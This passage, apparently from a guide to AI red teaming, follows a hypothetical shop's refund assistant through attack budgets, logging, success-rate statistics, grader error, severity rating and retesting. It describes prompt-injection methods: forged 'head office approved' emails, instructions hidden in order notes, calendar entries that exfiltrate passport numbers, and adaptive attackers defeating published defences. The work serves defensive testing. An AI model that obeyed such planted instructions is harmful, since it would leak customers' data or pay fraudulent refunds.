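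In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) claim that automation can reduce red teaming from weeks to hours. They work for Dreadnode, which sells the platform they describe. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and an AI agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, writes the test program, runs it and prepares a report. In the case study, the agent tested Meta's Llama Scout model on 68 harmful goals. It ran 674 attacks, consisting of 7,727 attempts, in about three hours.

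The case study measured the three hours but not the weeks of manual work, since no experts did the same job by hand. It acknowledges that a comprehensive assessment would take days. The model attacked in the study only produces text, whereas testing the refund assistant would require a staging copy, test orders and checks on the refund tool. The study does not show how much of that work the agent could save.

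Their reported success rate of 85 per cent is also doubtful. Of the 674 attacks, 401 ended in a full jailbreak, 20 in partial compliance and 253 in a refusal, so only about 62 per cent succeeded at least partly. The 85 per cent figure matches the platform's 573 findings, which is 152 more than the full and partial successes combined. The platform rated exactly 152 findings as low severity, so it appears to have counted 152 refusals as successes. The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the answers, so any blind spot it has could affect both.

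*Render Before Reading* comes closer to a fair comparison because people and automated attackers worked on largely the same tasks. Seven experts spent 144 hours, at a cost of about 20,000 dollars, and submitted 2,894 attack strategies. Of these, 386 worked against at least one model, either as text or as an image, which comes to about 52 dollars per successful strategy. Because a human strategy counted as successful if it beat any of the models, the 13 per cent success rate is not comparable with an automated attacker's rate against a single model. The experts also covered only 42 of the 45 combinations of task and attack goal, and the researchers counted the human contribution to the other three as zero.

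Contest rules can favour one type of attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), human contestants had to make an agent carry out the attacker's task and still complete the user's original one, while automated attacks only had to achieve the attacker's task. The researchers therefore rescored the human results by the easier standard before reporting them. They also paid 200 dollars for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge, which may have encouraged contestants to shorten a known attack instead of looking for a new one.

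None of these studies compares people and programs under the same time limit, budget and success test, so an organisation can't use them to decide how many testers to replace. The shop can still have a program send the 50 stored emails from March while people look for attacks that exploit how its assistant handles orders. An automated attacker can then look for better versions of whatever the people find.

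### Repeats and budgets

Rewording an attack can find a better one, but testers have to repeat the same attack to learn how reliably it works. An automated attacker rewords its emails, so if the 37th obtains a refund, the testers know only that this email worked once. They should send it again unchanged to estimate its success rate. They should also rerun the whole search, because the attacker's output varies too, and a second search might succeed after five emails or not at all.

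When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an image generator for gender bias, they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. One prompt asked for a secretary talking to a boss. They needed the repeats because a single picture of a female secretary could not show whether the generator was biased.

The number of attempts can greatly change the apparent result. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan AI held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and competed for $171,800 in prizes. The models worked as agents with simulated tools in 44 scenarios, including one in which the model was a medical clerk that had to keep patients' records private. Automated graders judged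 the attacks, and participants could appeal to human experts.

More than 62,000 attacks in the competition succeeded, or about 3.4 per cent of attempts. The researchers report a success rate of 12.7 per cent because they divide by user sessions, each of which can contain many attempts. Participants eventually obtained every kind of forbidden behaviour from every model, so by that measure the rate is 100 per cent.

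In their newer competition, Dziemian and colleagues found attack success rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overall, about 3.2 per cent of attempts succeeded. The models and tasks were different, so comparing this rate with either 12.7 or 3.4 per cent does not show how much progress has been made.

Results from the Gray Swan competition suggest that the shop should concentrate its budget on emails and order notes. When participants tried to make an agent take a forbidden action, they succeeded in 36.8 per cent of sessions when they hid instructions in outside data and in 4.2 per cent when they asked directly. Participants chose their own targets, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

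The organisers later selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt for each behaviour, they made the models break their rules on 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100 per cent for most models. These rates apply to an attacker who already has proven attacks, and a beginner would probably need more attempts. A team that reports only the first attempt could still make a system look much safer than it is.

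Testers need to fix the attacker's budget in advance and report it with the result. The budget for an automated attack includes the number of attempts, the attacker model and the feedback it receives, while the budget for human attackers includes their hours and expertise. *ConArtist* (2026) compares automated attacks on agents that operate computers, and gives every method the same attacker model, targets, scenarios and success criteria, with at most three attempts. This makes the comparison fairer, but it cannot show which method would be ahead after 50 attempts.

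### What to log

In step 9 of the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide, testers save every log their automated tools can produce. For manual attacks, they send traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between the tester and the system and records what passes between them. They also take screenshots of successful attacks. The following records would let a later team repeat an attack on the refund assistant.

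| Record | What to save | Why a later cycle needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version name and time of the test | The supplier may update the model without changing its general name |
| Settings | Randomness setting and maximum reply length | A different setting can change the success rate |
| Rest of the system | System prompt, filter rules, tool permissions, refund limit and test orders | A change in any of these could explain a different result |
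| Attack | Exact email or order note, including its formatting, and the account that sent it | A summary may leave out the detail that made the attack work |
| Trace | Everything the model read and wrote, and every tool call with its inputs and result | Developers can see which defence failed |
| Attacker and budget | Tester or attacker model, its instructions, the feedback it saw and the attempt number | A stronger attacker could look like a weaker system |
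| Grader | Rule or model version, verdict and any explanation | A new grader may judge the same response differently |

The trace needs to include tool calls because the assistant's reply may be wrong about what happened. It could tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the tool has rejected the request, or apologise for refusing after the payment has gone through. Testers should also keep the failed attempts, which they need to calculate a success rate. They should record a timeout in the supplier's service as an error, not a refusal.

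Records of model versions matter even within one series of tests. During the 400 days that Mulla and colleagues studied, some Crucible challenges moved to a different model, often because a supplier had retired the old one. The researchers list which model each challenge used and when. Without those dates, a reader could mistake a change of model for an improvement in the players' skill.

The platform that Dheekonda and colleagues describe automatically records every prompt, response, change of wording and grading decision, so testers do not have to remember to do it. This is one of its more convincing advantages. A later team can apply a new grader to the stored responses without attacking the system again, but it still has to repeat each attack to compare success rates. The organisation should protect these logs as strictly as the red-team reports and decide how long to keep them.

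### What execution hands over

The testers hand over logs rather than conclusions because the grader's verdicts are provisional. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes a tournament in which automated attackers faced five defending models. Human annotators and a static analysis tool, which inspects code without running it, could each count an attack as successful. The tool recorded most of the successes against every defender, and the annotators recorded none against one of them. This does not establish which was right, but anyone who kept only the total score could not investigate the difference.

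Suppose the shop's testers finish their five days with records of all 1,700 attempts. An automatic rule has marked 31 as successes because the refund tool recorded a payment. Nobody has yet checked whether some of the test orders qualified for a refund anyway, or whether the other payments all have the same cause. The logs may also contain a reply that reveals part of another customer's address, which the rule missed because it searched only for complete addresses.

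## Turning results into findings

The shop's September logs contain 31 attempts that ended in a payment. Before the developers change anything, the testers have to work out which payments were unauthorised, how many separate weaknesses caused them and how serious each weakness is. They also have to decide how far to trust the measured success rate, since a few hundred emails and an imperfect grader can make it misleading.

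### From payments to causes

The testers first check each payment against the shop's refund policy. Suppose 7 of the 31 test orders qualified for a refund because their records showed that the goods had arrived broken. The assistant correctly refunded those orders, which leaves 24 unauthorised payments.

The same mistake can affect a whole set of attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study of jailbreaks. Ten concerned political activities, a category in which the earlier study had reported jailbreak success rates above 80 per cent. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy in only one of the ten cases. Seven were borderline and two broke no rule, so a model could be marked as failing most of this test without doing much wrong.

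The testers also read a sample of the supposed failures to look for successes that the automatic rule missed. They find a reply that gives another customer's street without the house number. They correct the rule, apply it to all 1,700 saved records and find two more.

Next, the testers remove duplicates. They can reasonably treat two attacks as duplicates if one repair would stop both. Suppose 15 of the 24 payments came from emails claiming, in several wordings, that head office had approved the refund, and 9 came from an instruction hidden in an order note. Developers would receive several nearly identical reports if the testers reported each wording separately. But if the testers merged everything into "prompt injection", the developers might repair the email route and forget the order notes.

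To find out, the testers change one thing at a time. They remove the claim about head office and send the email again. They move the hidden instruction from the order note into an email to see whether the filter catches it there. They also bypass the model and request a refund directly from the refund tool for an order that doesn't qualify. If the tool pays, only the model checks whether an order qualifies, and this gap made all 24 payments possible. The unfiltered order notes are a separate finding, because a stricter refund tool would not block a hidden instruction to reveal customers' addresses, and the leaked streets are a third finding.

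Majumdar and colleagues want red teams and developers to examine causes together and without blame. Here, the people who built the refund tool may have assumed that the model would reject bad requests, while the people who wrote the system prompt assumed that the tool would. Neither group is likely to say so if the meeting is about assigning blame.

Causes inside the model are harder to establish. The shop can't inspect a rented model, and if the testers ask the assistant why it paid, its answer is more generated text, not reliable evidence of the cause. In that case, the testers should record the conditions under which the attack works and report the mechanism as unknown.

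### How certain a success rate is

One confirmed payment proves that an attack can work. Chouldechova and colleagues do not object to red teaming that shows only this, since it can uncover problems nobody had thought of. The shop needs a success rate only to judge how much an attack matters or whether a repair has helped, and such rates are easy to misread.

Suppose that in one cycle 12 of 400 injection attempts cause an unauthorised refund, a rate of 3 per cent. The developers make a fix, and in the next cycle 6 of 400 new attempts succeed, half the previous rate at 1.5 per cent.

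We can check whether chance could explain the drop by assuming that the fix did nothing. All 800 attempts then share one success rate, best estimated as 18/800, or 2.25 per cent. The difference between two groups of 400 would vary between experiments with a standard error of √(0.0225 × 0.9775 × (1/400 + 1/400)), or about 0.0105. Dividing the observed difference of 0.015 by this standard error gives z ≈ 1.43. A useless fix would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 15 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.15). By convention, researchers usually want this figure to be below 5 per cent, which requires z to be at least 1.96.

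The test was too small to show whether the fix worked. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from about half a percentage point worse to 3.5 points better, so the fix could have helped a lot or not at all.

The shop can calculate in advance how many attempts it needs. If the true rates before and after a fix are p₁ and p₂, each cycle needs roughly n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² attempts. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, or an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Detecting a drop from 3 to 1.5 per cent with that power takes about 1,530 attempts per cycle. With 400, the power is only about 30 per cent, so the shop would usually fail to detect the drop.

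A team that can't run 3,060 attempts can test the fix with an attack that succeeds more often. If the attack works 30 per cent of the time before the fix and 15 per cent after it, the same formula gives about 118 attempts per cycle. Such an attack is worth stopping, but the result applies only to that attack.

These calculations use a normal approximation, which is unreliable when there are few attempts or successes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using such approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points. The refund example has 800 attempts but only 18 successes. Fisher's exact test, which avoids the approximation, gives p ≈ 0.23, so the evidence that the fix worked is even weaker.

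The problem is worse in smaller tests. In *AVISE*, Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) present an open-source tool for testing AI systems and argue for repeating each test under the same conditions and pooling the results. In their demonstration, a user pretends to want to prevent a crime and gradually gets the model to explain how to commit it. They tried 25 such conversations on each of nine models.

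One of the models, Qwen 3.5, gave in twice in 25 conversations, or 8 per cent of the time. The simplest approximate interval is about −3 to 19 per cent, which includes impossible negative values. Lempinen and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small counts, and get 2 to 25 per cent. Nemotron 3 Super gave in three times, with an interval of 4 to 30 per cent, so this evidence is too weak to rank the two models. The published figures include only one attempt per conversation and model, despite the argument for repetition. More repeats would narrow the intervals, but the results would still apply only to those 25 conversations.

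### A test with no findings

One of the shop's new attacks fails all 300 times in September. By the planners' calculation, its success rate is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but it could still be close to 1 per cent. At that rate, a fraudster who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one refund (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

The report should therefore name the attack and give the number of attempts and the upper limit on the success rate, for example "No successes in 300 attempts, so the rate for this email is probably below 1 per cent". The testers don't know enough to write "The assistant resists prompt injection", since a fraudster can write a different email.

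Zero successes can also mean the test was broken. The staging mailbox may have stopped delivering messages, or the refund tool may have been offline all week. The OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to confirm that defences work under normal conditions before they attack. Testers should also check that the test can register a success. For example, they can switch off the assistant's defences on the staging copy, send an attack email that normally works without them, and make sure the grader records the payment.

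### Attempts that resemble each other

The calculations so far treat every attempt as independent, but testers often write a handful of templates and vary the customer's name, the order number and a few words. If the filter recognises one template, all its versions may fail together. A team that sends 400 versions of one email learns much more about that email than about prompt injection in general.

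The AVISE results show that outcomes can depend strongly on the template. The 25 conversations cover only six crimes. In the version of the test where a second model adapted each message to the target's replies, people judged as successful 27 of the 45 conversations about making a pipe bomb, but only 7 of the 45 about cleaning up a crime scene. A different mix of crimes would have changed every model's score.

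Statisticians allow for this by reducing the number of attempts to an effective number. If each template supplies m of the n attempts, the effective number is roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ measures how alike the outcomes from one template are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If the shop's 400 attempts come from 8 templates with 50 attempts each, and ρ is 0.1, they carry about as much information as 68 independent attempts. If this applies in both cycles, z for the halved refund rate falls from 1.43 to about 0.59, which is very little evidence of a real improvement.

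This correction can be large. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, cites Miller (2024) as showing that accounting for repeated samples of the same item can more than triple standard errors. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as throwing away eight of every nine attempts.

How much the correction matters depends on what the shop wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A shop that wants to know whether a new model handles its 50 stored attack emails can repeat those emails alone. If it wants to know how the assistant would handle similar emails from strangers, it needs more templates, because extra repeats of the old ones soon stop helping.

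NIST also recommends statistical models that separate variation between questions from variation in the answers to one question. This is particularly useful for security, because an average can hide a single effective attack. Ten templates that each work 3 per cent of the time have the same average as one that works 30 per cent of the time and nine that never work. In the second case, a fraudster who finds the working template can keep using it and succeed 30 per cent of the time. Testers should therefore report a rate for each template as well as the average.

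### When the grader is wrong

A simple rule is enough to grade refunds, but the shop may need a language model to grade a leaked address or an abusive reply, and that model will sometimes be wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes it marks as successes, and its specificity is the share of real failures it marks as failures.

Suppose a grader with 90 per cent sensitivity and 97 per cent specificity flags 50 of 1,000 replies, or 5 per cent, as leaking personal data. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It estimates the true rate as (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). In this example, that is 0.02 / 0.87, or about 2.3 per cent. By this estimate, about 23 replies leaked personal data and the grader caught about 21 of them. The other 29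 or so flags were false alarms among the 977 harmless replies.

This problem is worse when attacks rarely succeed, because the grader has more failures to misjudge. With this grader, an assistant that never leaked data would still appear to leak it 3 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues show that grader errors inflate low rates and reduce high ones. Owners hope for low attack success rates, so the rates they measure will usually be inflated.

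The correction adds its own uncertainty, because someone has to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its verdicts with human ones. If the shop has done this for 100 leaks and 100 harmless replies, the interval that Lee and colleagues propose runs from zero to about 6 per cent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because it then involves dividing by a number close to zero. With only 50 flagged replies, the shop would do better to have someone read them all, though the formula is more useful with 50,000 replies.

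It also assumes that the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on the new replies as on the ones people checked. The AVISE results are a good reason to doubt this. Lempinen and colleagues ran their 25 conversations with and without the second model that adapted the messages, then read all 450 transcripts themselves.

| Version of the attack | Successes according to the grader | Successes according to people | Grader's sensitivity | Grader's specificity |
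|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted messages, 225 conversations | 113 (50%) | 108 (48%) | 94% | 90% |
| Fixed messages, 225 conversations | 60 (27%) | 19 (8%) | 84% | 79% |

The grader was nearly right about the adapted attack, but 44 of the 60 successes it reported for the fixed one were false. As a result, adapting the messages roughly doubled the success rate according to the grader, but raised it almost sixfold according to the human readers. The correction would not have closed this gap if a team had measured the grader's error rates only on adapted conversations. With those rates, the formula lowers the fixed attack's 27 per cent to about 20 per cent, which is still more than twice the human figure. The grader was a small model and the readers had built the tool, so the exact numbers may not apply to other graders.

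*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found similar shifts with four other graders. The researchers tried five attack methods on four open models and collected 6,642 human judgements of the responses. The graders' accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic, and on average was only slightly better than chance. That average overstates how unreliable the graders are, because people labelled only responses that another grader had already called harmful, which left out the easy refusals that make up most ordinary tests.

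Some attacks generate thousands of responses and keep one that the grader marks as a success. If a grader correctly labels 97 per cent of harmless responses, it has a 95 per cent chance of wrongly marking at least one out of 100 as a success. An automated attack that stops at its first reported success may therefore have found only a grading error. The researchers found that results became more reliable when they collected several reported successes for each harmful behaviour.

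A team can account for both the grader's errors and the similarity of its attempts in one interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this in a study of peer review, where a model judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers drew a random sample of the 82 papers, with repeats allowed, and kept all the comments on each paper together. They also drew new values for the model's sensitivity and specificity, to reflect the limited number of human checks, and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula. The middle 95 per cent of the results formed the interval. The shop could do the same with templates in place of papers, although eight templates would give only a rough answer.

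### Comparing two cycles

A fair comparison changes only the thing the shop wants to study. The testers should keep the same attacker, with the same knowledge, instructions and number of attempts at each goal. The test orders, definition of success and grader should also stay the same. If the developers add a filter in the same month as the supplier replaces the model, the testers cannot tell which of the two caused a change in the rate.

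Differences in the number of attempts per goal cause some of the worst confusion when results are compared. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89 per cent and another 31 per cent. The first method could draw on 392 responses to each prompt, and the second only one. A prompt that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so much of the gap may come from the scoring. They also sent requests without a jailbreak to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88 per cent on the same model, though with a different grader.

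The Gray Swan competition showed the same effect for agents. If a company counted only first attempts in March and allowed ten in September, its system would appear to have become less secure even if it had not changed.

Using the same grader in both cycles is necessary but may not be enough. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example with two systems that attackers can break half the time, and a grader that is 80 per cent accurate on both. The grader tends to miss successful attacks on one system, which gives a measured rate of 46 per cent, and to count failed attacks on the other as successes, which gives 60 per cent. When the shop's supplier replaces the model, the testers should have people check a fresh sample of the grader's verdicts, because the new model may phrase its refusals differently.

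The definition of success needs the same care. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions would never work. Lempinen and colleagues asked whether the response could realistically help someone commit the crime. A recipe for a bomb that could not explode might therefore count as a success in the first study but not in the second.

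Holding the attacks fixed is more awkward, because real attackers change theirs. The OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to reconsider their selection of attacks each time they rerun a test. But if the September attacks are better than the March ones, a higher success rate may reflect the change in attacks more than any change in the assistant. The shop can get around this by keeping a copy of the old system and sending the new attacks to both versions in the same week. Once the supplier retires the old model, the shop has to report separate rates for the stored attacks and the new ones, and it can compare only the stored-attack rate with March.

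A team that makes many comparisons will also find differences that aren't real. If it compares 20 attacks separately at the 5 per cent significance level and nothing has changed, it should expect about one to look better or worse by chance. The testers can retest any surprising result with fresh attempts before reporting it.

### Severity and ownership

Testers rate the severity of each finding so that developers know what to work on first. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests that testers consider how much an agent can do on its own, whether the effects last beyond one session, whether they can spread to other agents and whether anyone can undo them. For example, the shop may recover a mistaken refund, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger.

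Likelihood is harder to rate, because the success rate in a test doesn't show how many people will try the attack. Testers should assume that attackers know the attack, so its likelihood is high if attackers can send it directly, for example in an email to the shop. For an order note, testers also have to consider how easily an attacker could get access to the database and plant the text unnoticed.

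Many organisations score likelihood and harm from 1 to 5 and multiply the two, which can give a serious problem and a trivial one the same score. Suppose that in 1 of 300 attempts a hidden instruction makes the assistant send out thousands of customers' addresses, which would cost the shop about 250,000 dollars. Another instruction makes it end its reply with a silly rhyme in 120 of 300 attempts, at a cost of perhaps a dollar in staff time. The leak scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for harm, and the rhyme scores 5 and 1, so both get an overall score of 5.

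The expected loss per attempt is about 40 cents for the rhyme and about 833 dollars for the leak. The leak's rate is very uncertain, since 1 success in 300 is compatible with anything from about 0.008 to 1.8 per cent. Even at the bottom of that range, the leak's expected loss is about 21 dollars per attempt, more than 50 times that of the rhyme. The OWASP AI Exchange is therefore right to warn against dismissing a serious outcome just because testers seldom saw it.

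The rhyme still belongs in the report. The Japan AI Safety Institute points out that weaknesses which do no direct harm can help an attacker prepare something worse. A fraudster could use the rhyme to learn which hidden instructions the assistant obeys, and then ask for money. The testers can rate it low and link it to the more serious finding with the same cause. They shouldn't rate it by the worst thing a prompt injection could do, because every prompt injection would then end up at the top of the list.

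The Japan AI Safety Institute divides the rating between two reports. The red team describes the attack, why it counts as a success, what it could do to the system and whether the operators noticed it. The managers responsible for the system then add how likely the attack is and how much it would damage the business. They know what a day without refunds would cost, but they may have promised to launch the assistant on time. It would be wise to keep the red team's view of the severity in the final report, especially where the managers have lowered it.

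Each finding also needs an owner who can change the part that failed. For a weakness in the rented model, the owner should still be someone at the shop, because the supplier does not bear the shop's losses and may never respond. Majumdar and colleagues accept that an organisation need not address every risk its red team finds, but the owner has to be open about any decision to leave one unaddressed. The shop's September cycle produces three findings.

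| Finding | Evidence and conditions | Severity | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund tool pays without checking whether the order qualifies | 24 unauthorised payments in 1,700 attempts; the tool also paid when testers bypassed the model | High, because any customer can try it repeatedly for up to 200 dollars a time | Head of payment software |
| Order notes reach the model without passing a filter | 9 unauthorised payments in 300 attempts by a tester acting as a warehouse worker | Medium, because the attacker needs permission to edit orders | Lead developer of the assistant |
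| Replies can reveal another customer's street | 3 replies in 1,700 attempts, confirmed by a person | High, because the shop cannot undo a leak | Developer of the order search |

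## Fixing and retesting

Each of the shop's three findings has an owner, who has to decide whether and how to fix it. The testers then have to attack the assistant again, because a fix that stops the recorded attack may not stop a different one.

### Choosing a response

In step 14 of the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide, the managers responsible for the system rank the findings by urgency and risk, then respond in stages with emergency, provisional and fundamental measures. For the refund tool, the emergency measure could be to have staff approve every refund, starting immediately. A provisional measure could be a filter that looks for hidden instructions in emails and order notes. The fundamental measure would be to rewrite the tool so that it looks up the order itself and pays only if the order qualifies.

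Temporary measures can easily become permanent, because once the losses stop, the rewrite seems less urgent. They also take up staff time. If the shop pays 300 refunds a day and each approval takes two minutes, staff spend ten hours a day on approvals. The plan should therefore give every temporary measure an end date and an owner.

The guide also recommends combining measures that prevent an attack, detect it and limit the damage. The rewritten tool would prevent wrong refunds, an alert could detect several refunds going to one bank account, and a procedure for recalling payments would reduce the loss.

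The owner can also accept the risk. Suppose an attack still obtains a refund 1.5 per cent of the time after a fix. With refunds of up to 200 dollars, each attempt costs the shop up to 3 dollars on average. A hundred attempts a month would cost up to 300 dollars, which may be less than the cost of a better fix, but ten thousand would cost up to 30,000 dollars. The record should state the measured success rate, the expected number of attempts, who accepted the risk and what would reopen the decision, such as a higher refund limit. The risk of leaking customers' streets is harder to accept, because the customers would bear the harm and nobody has consulted them.

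### Where to put the fix

Developers can change the model's instructions, the filters around it, the model itself, what its tools are allowed to do, or the design of the whole system. The times below are rough estimates for a small system like the shop's.

| Place | Change to the refund assistant | Time | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Tell the model to ignore claims that head office has approved a refund | Hours | The model may answer other emails differently |
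| Input filter | Block emails and order notes that contain hidden instructions | Days | The filter may block honest customers |
| Output filter | Hold any reply that contains someone else's address | Days | The filter may hold replies about gifts sent to a friend |
| Model training | Train the model to ignore instructions in material it reads | Weeks or months | The model may get worse at other tasks |
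| Tool permissions | Require staff approval for every refund | Hours | Customers wait longer and staff have more work |
| System design | Make the refund tool check the order itself | Weeks | An incomplete rule may reject valid refunds |

New instructions are quick to write, but their effect can depend on where in the prompt they are placed. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google DeepMind's early tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash, in which one attack worked 98.4 per cent of the time. Adding a description and two examples of prompt injection to the system prompt lowered this only to 89.6 per cent. Placing one example after the untrusted email lowered it to 19.8 per cent. However, instructions in that position also reduced the quality score for email summaries from 0.29 to as low as 0.12.

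Filters can also disrupt ordinary work. In the same early tests, a model that checked incoming emails for prompt injection flagged 82 per cent of harmless ones. The harmless emails were spam and the model had learned to recognise unsafe content, so it would probably do better on a normal mailbox. But even a 1 per cent error rate would block ten emails a day at a shop that receives 1,000 honest customer emails daily.

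An output filter can work very well when it can be given the exact text to block. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks from a program that adapted after failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary code checked each response before delivery, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. The secrets in that test had been planted in the system, so the code could search for them directly. Addresses are harder to detect, and the shop's testers found that their rule for complete addresses missed a street without a house number.

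Limits on the refund tool don't depend on anyone recognising the attack. If the tool checks the order, the wording of the email no longer matters. However, the check is only as reliable as the data it uses. If the tool pays whenever the order record shows that goods arrived broken, a dishonest warehouse worker can mark the goods as broken instead of hiding instructions in an order note. The developers should therefore also restrict who can edit that field.

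### Three ways to retest

Testers can replay the attacks that worked, try variants of them or let an attacker adapt to the fixed system. In the earlier example, 12 of 400 attempts obtained an unauthorised refund. The developers add an email filter, which blocks all 12 successful attacks when they replay them. The testers then send 400 new attacks, and 6 succeed. Anyone who saw only the replay would think the problem was solved, but the new attacks show that it isn't, and the drop from 12 to 6 is small enough to be chance.

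Replaying the original attack takes minutes and checks that the fix is switched on and handles the cases the developers had in mind. The Japan AI Safety Institute has testers keep detailed records partly so that they can do this. If the attack succeeds even once, the fix is incomplete, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that the fix works, particularly if the attack was unreliable before the fix.

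Testers can check how far the fix reaches by trying variants of the attack. They can replace "head office" with "the regional manager", translate the email, move the instruction to an order note or spread it over two messages. If they change one thing at a time, they can tell the developers what the filter missed. Some defences have predictable gaps. One that Shi and colleagues tried inserts a marker every eight characters to break up malicious instructions. They expect it to work poorly in Chinese and Japanese, where one character can be a whole word.

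In the third kind of retest, the attacker starts from the goal and develops new attacks with the defence in place. This takes longer and costs more, so the shop might reserve it for severe findings and large changes. The attacker should have the same budget as before the fix.

Suppose the shop requires staff to approve every refund instead of adding the filter. The 12 emails may still persuade the assistant to request refunds, but the shop pays nothing until a member of staff approves. The testers should therefore count requests and payments separately. If 3 per cent of attacks lead to a request and staff wrongly approve 5 per cent of those requests, about 0.15 per cent of attacks obtain money.

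That calculation assumes that an email which fools the model is no more likely than any other to fool a person. This is doubtful if staff see only the assistant's summary, which may repeat the false claim about head office, so they should also see the order record and the original email. The testers can check the approval step by adding false requests to the queue on a busy day and counting how many of them staff approve. The testers also need to try sending a request straight to the refund tool, in case it pays without approval.

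### Google's tests of Gemini

Shi and colleagues' main experiments show how much the choice of retest can matter. In them, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar entry that an attacker wrote. The text contains hidden instructions to use another tool to send the attacker private information from the conversation, such as the user's passport number. The attacker cannot see the conversation, so the same text has to work in many different conversations.

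The researchers used three automated attackers. Actor Critic rewrites its text using feedback from a second model, which is given the probability that the target will make the harmful tool call. Beam Search adds random text and keeps whatever makes that call more likely. TAP uses only the target's responses, developing several versions of an attack and dropping the weak ones. In every setting, at least one attacker succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences. Creating a highly successful attack cost less than 10 dollars, an amount that a single fraudulent refund could cover.

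They then tested eight defences against attempts to steal a passport number through a calendar entry. They first used attacks developed against the undefended model, then let the attackers develop new ones with each defence in place. The table gives the best result any of the three attackers achieved and the number of queries that attacker used to develop the best adaptive attack.

| Defence | Old attacks | Adaptive attacks | Queries |
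|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of prompt injection in the prompt | 68% | 98% | 1,620 |
| Spotlighting: markers throughout the untrusted text | 75% | 82% | 3,640 |
| Paraphrasing the untrusted text | 77% | 95% | 1,080 |
| Warning after the untrusted text not to reveal private data | 6% | 11% | 1,080 |
| Filter for improbable text | 99.8% | 75% | 6,120 |
| The model checks its own response | 44% | 66% | 50,075 |
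| Another model compares the untrusted text with the response | 68% | 15% | 12,519 |
| Another model compares the user's request with the response | 0.4% | 3% | 540 |

Six of the eight defences did worse against adaptive attacks than against the old ones. The other two did better, which seems odd because an adaptive attacker could have used the old attacks too. The researchers suspect that these two defences gave the attackers confusing feedback, which led them to miss attacks that would have worked. A team that uses an adaptive attacker should therefore still replay its old attacks.

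The most effective defence checks whether the response makes sense given the user's request, without reading the untrusted text. For example, it can flag a response that sends a passport number when the user asked for a summary of a calendar entry. This would help the refund assistant less, because the customer making the request may also be the attacker, and a refund is a plausible response to a complaint. The warning also did well, but it could prevent a user from sharing private data on purpose. Shi and colleagues also think it may work less well against attacks that take several steps.

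Google also used the attacks to train Gemini 2.5. The researchers generated thousands of successful attacks and paired them with safe responses. They left the calendar tool out of the training data to see whether the protection would extend to it. Attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92 per cent of the time on that model and 18 per cent of the time when replayed on Gemini 2.5.

The adaptive attackers did much better. TAP's success rate fell from 99.8 to 53.6 per cent with emails, but only from 100 to 94.6 per cent with calendar entries. Training worked best against Beam Search's random text, whose success rate fell from 74.8 to 4.2 per cent with emails and from 98.6 per cent to zero with calendar entries. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the new model's security if they had stopped at the replay.

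The 18 and 94.6 per cent figures are not directly comparable, because the replay covered 1,799 prompts and five tools, while the higher figure is for the best attack on one task. The fall from 100 to 94.6 per cent better measures how little training helped on that task. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 lowered the rate to 6.2 per cent, so a simple instruction reduced it far more than training alone. Google ran these tests without the other safeguards around its public products, so success rates against those products may be lower.

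### Stronger attackers

Five months later, *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers' attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. Half of the researchers had also worked on the Gemini study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

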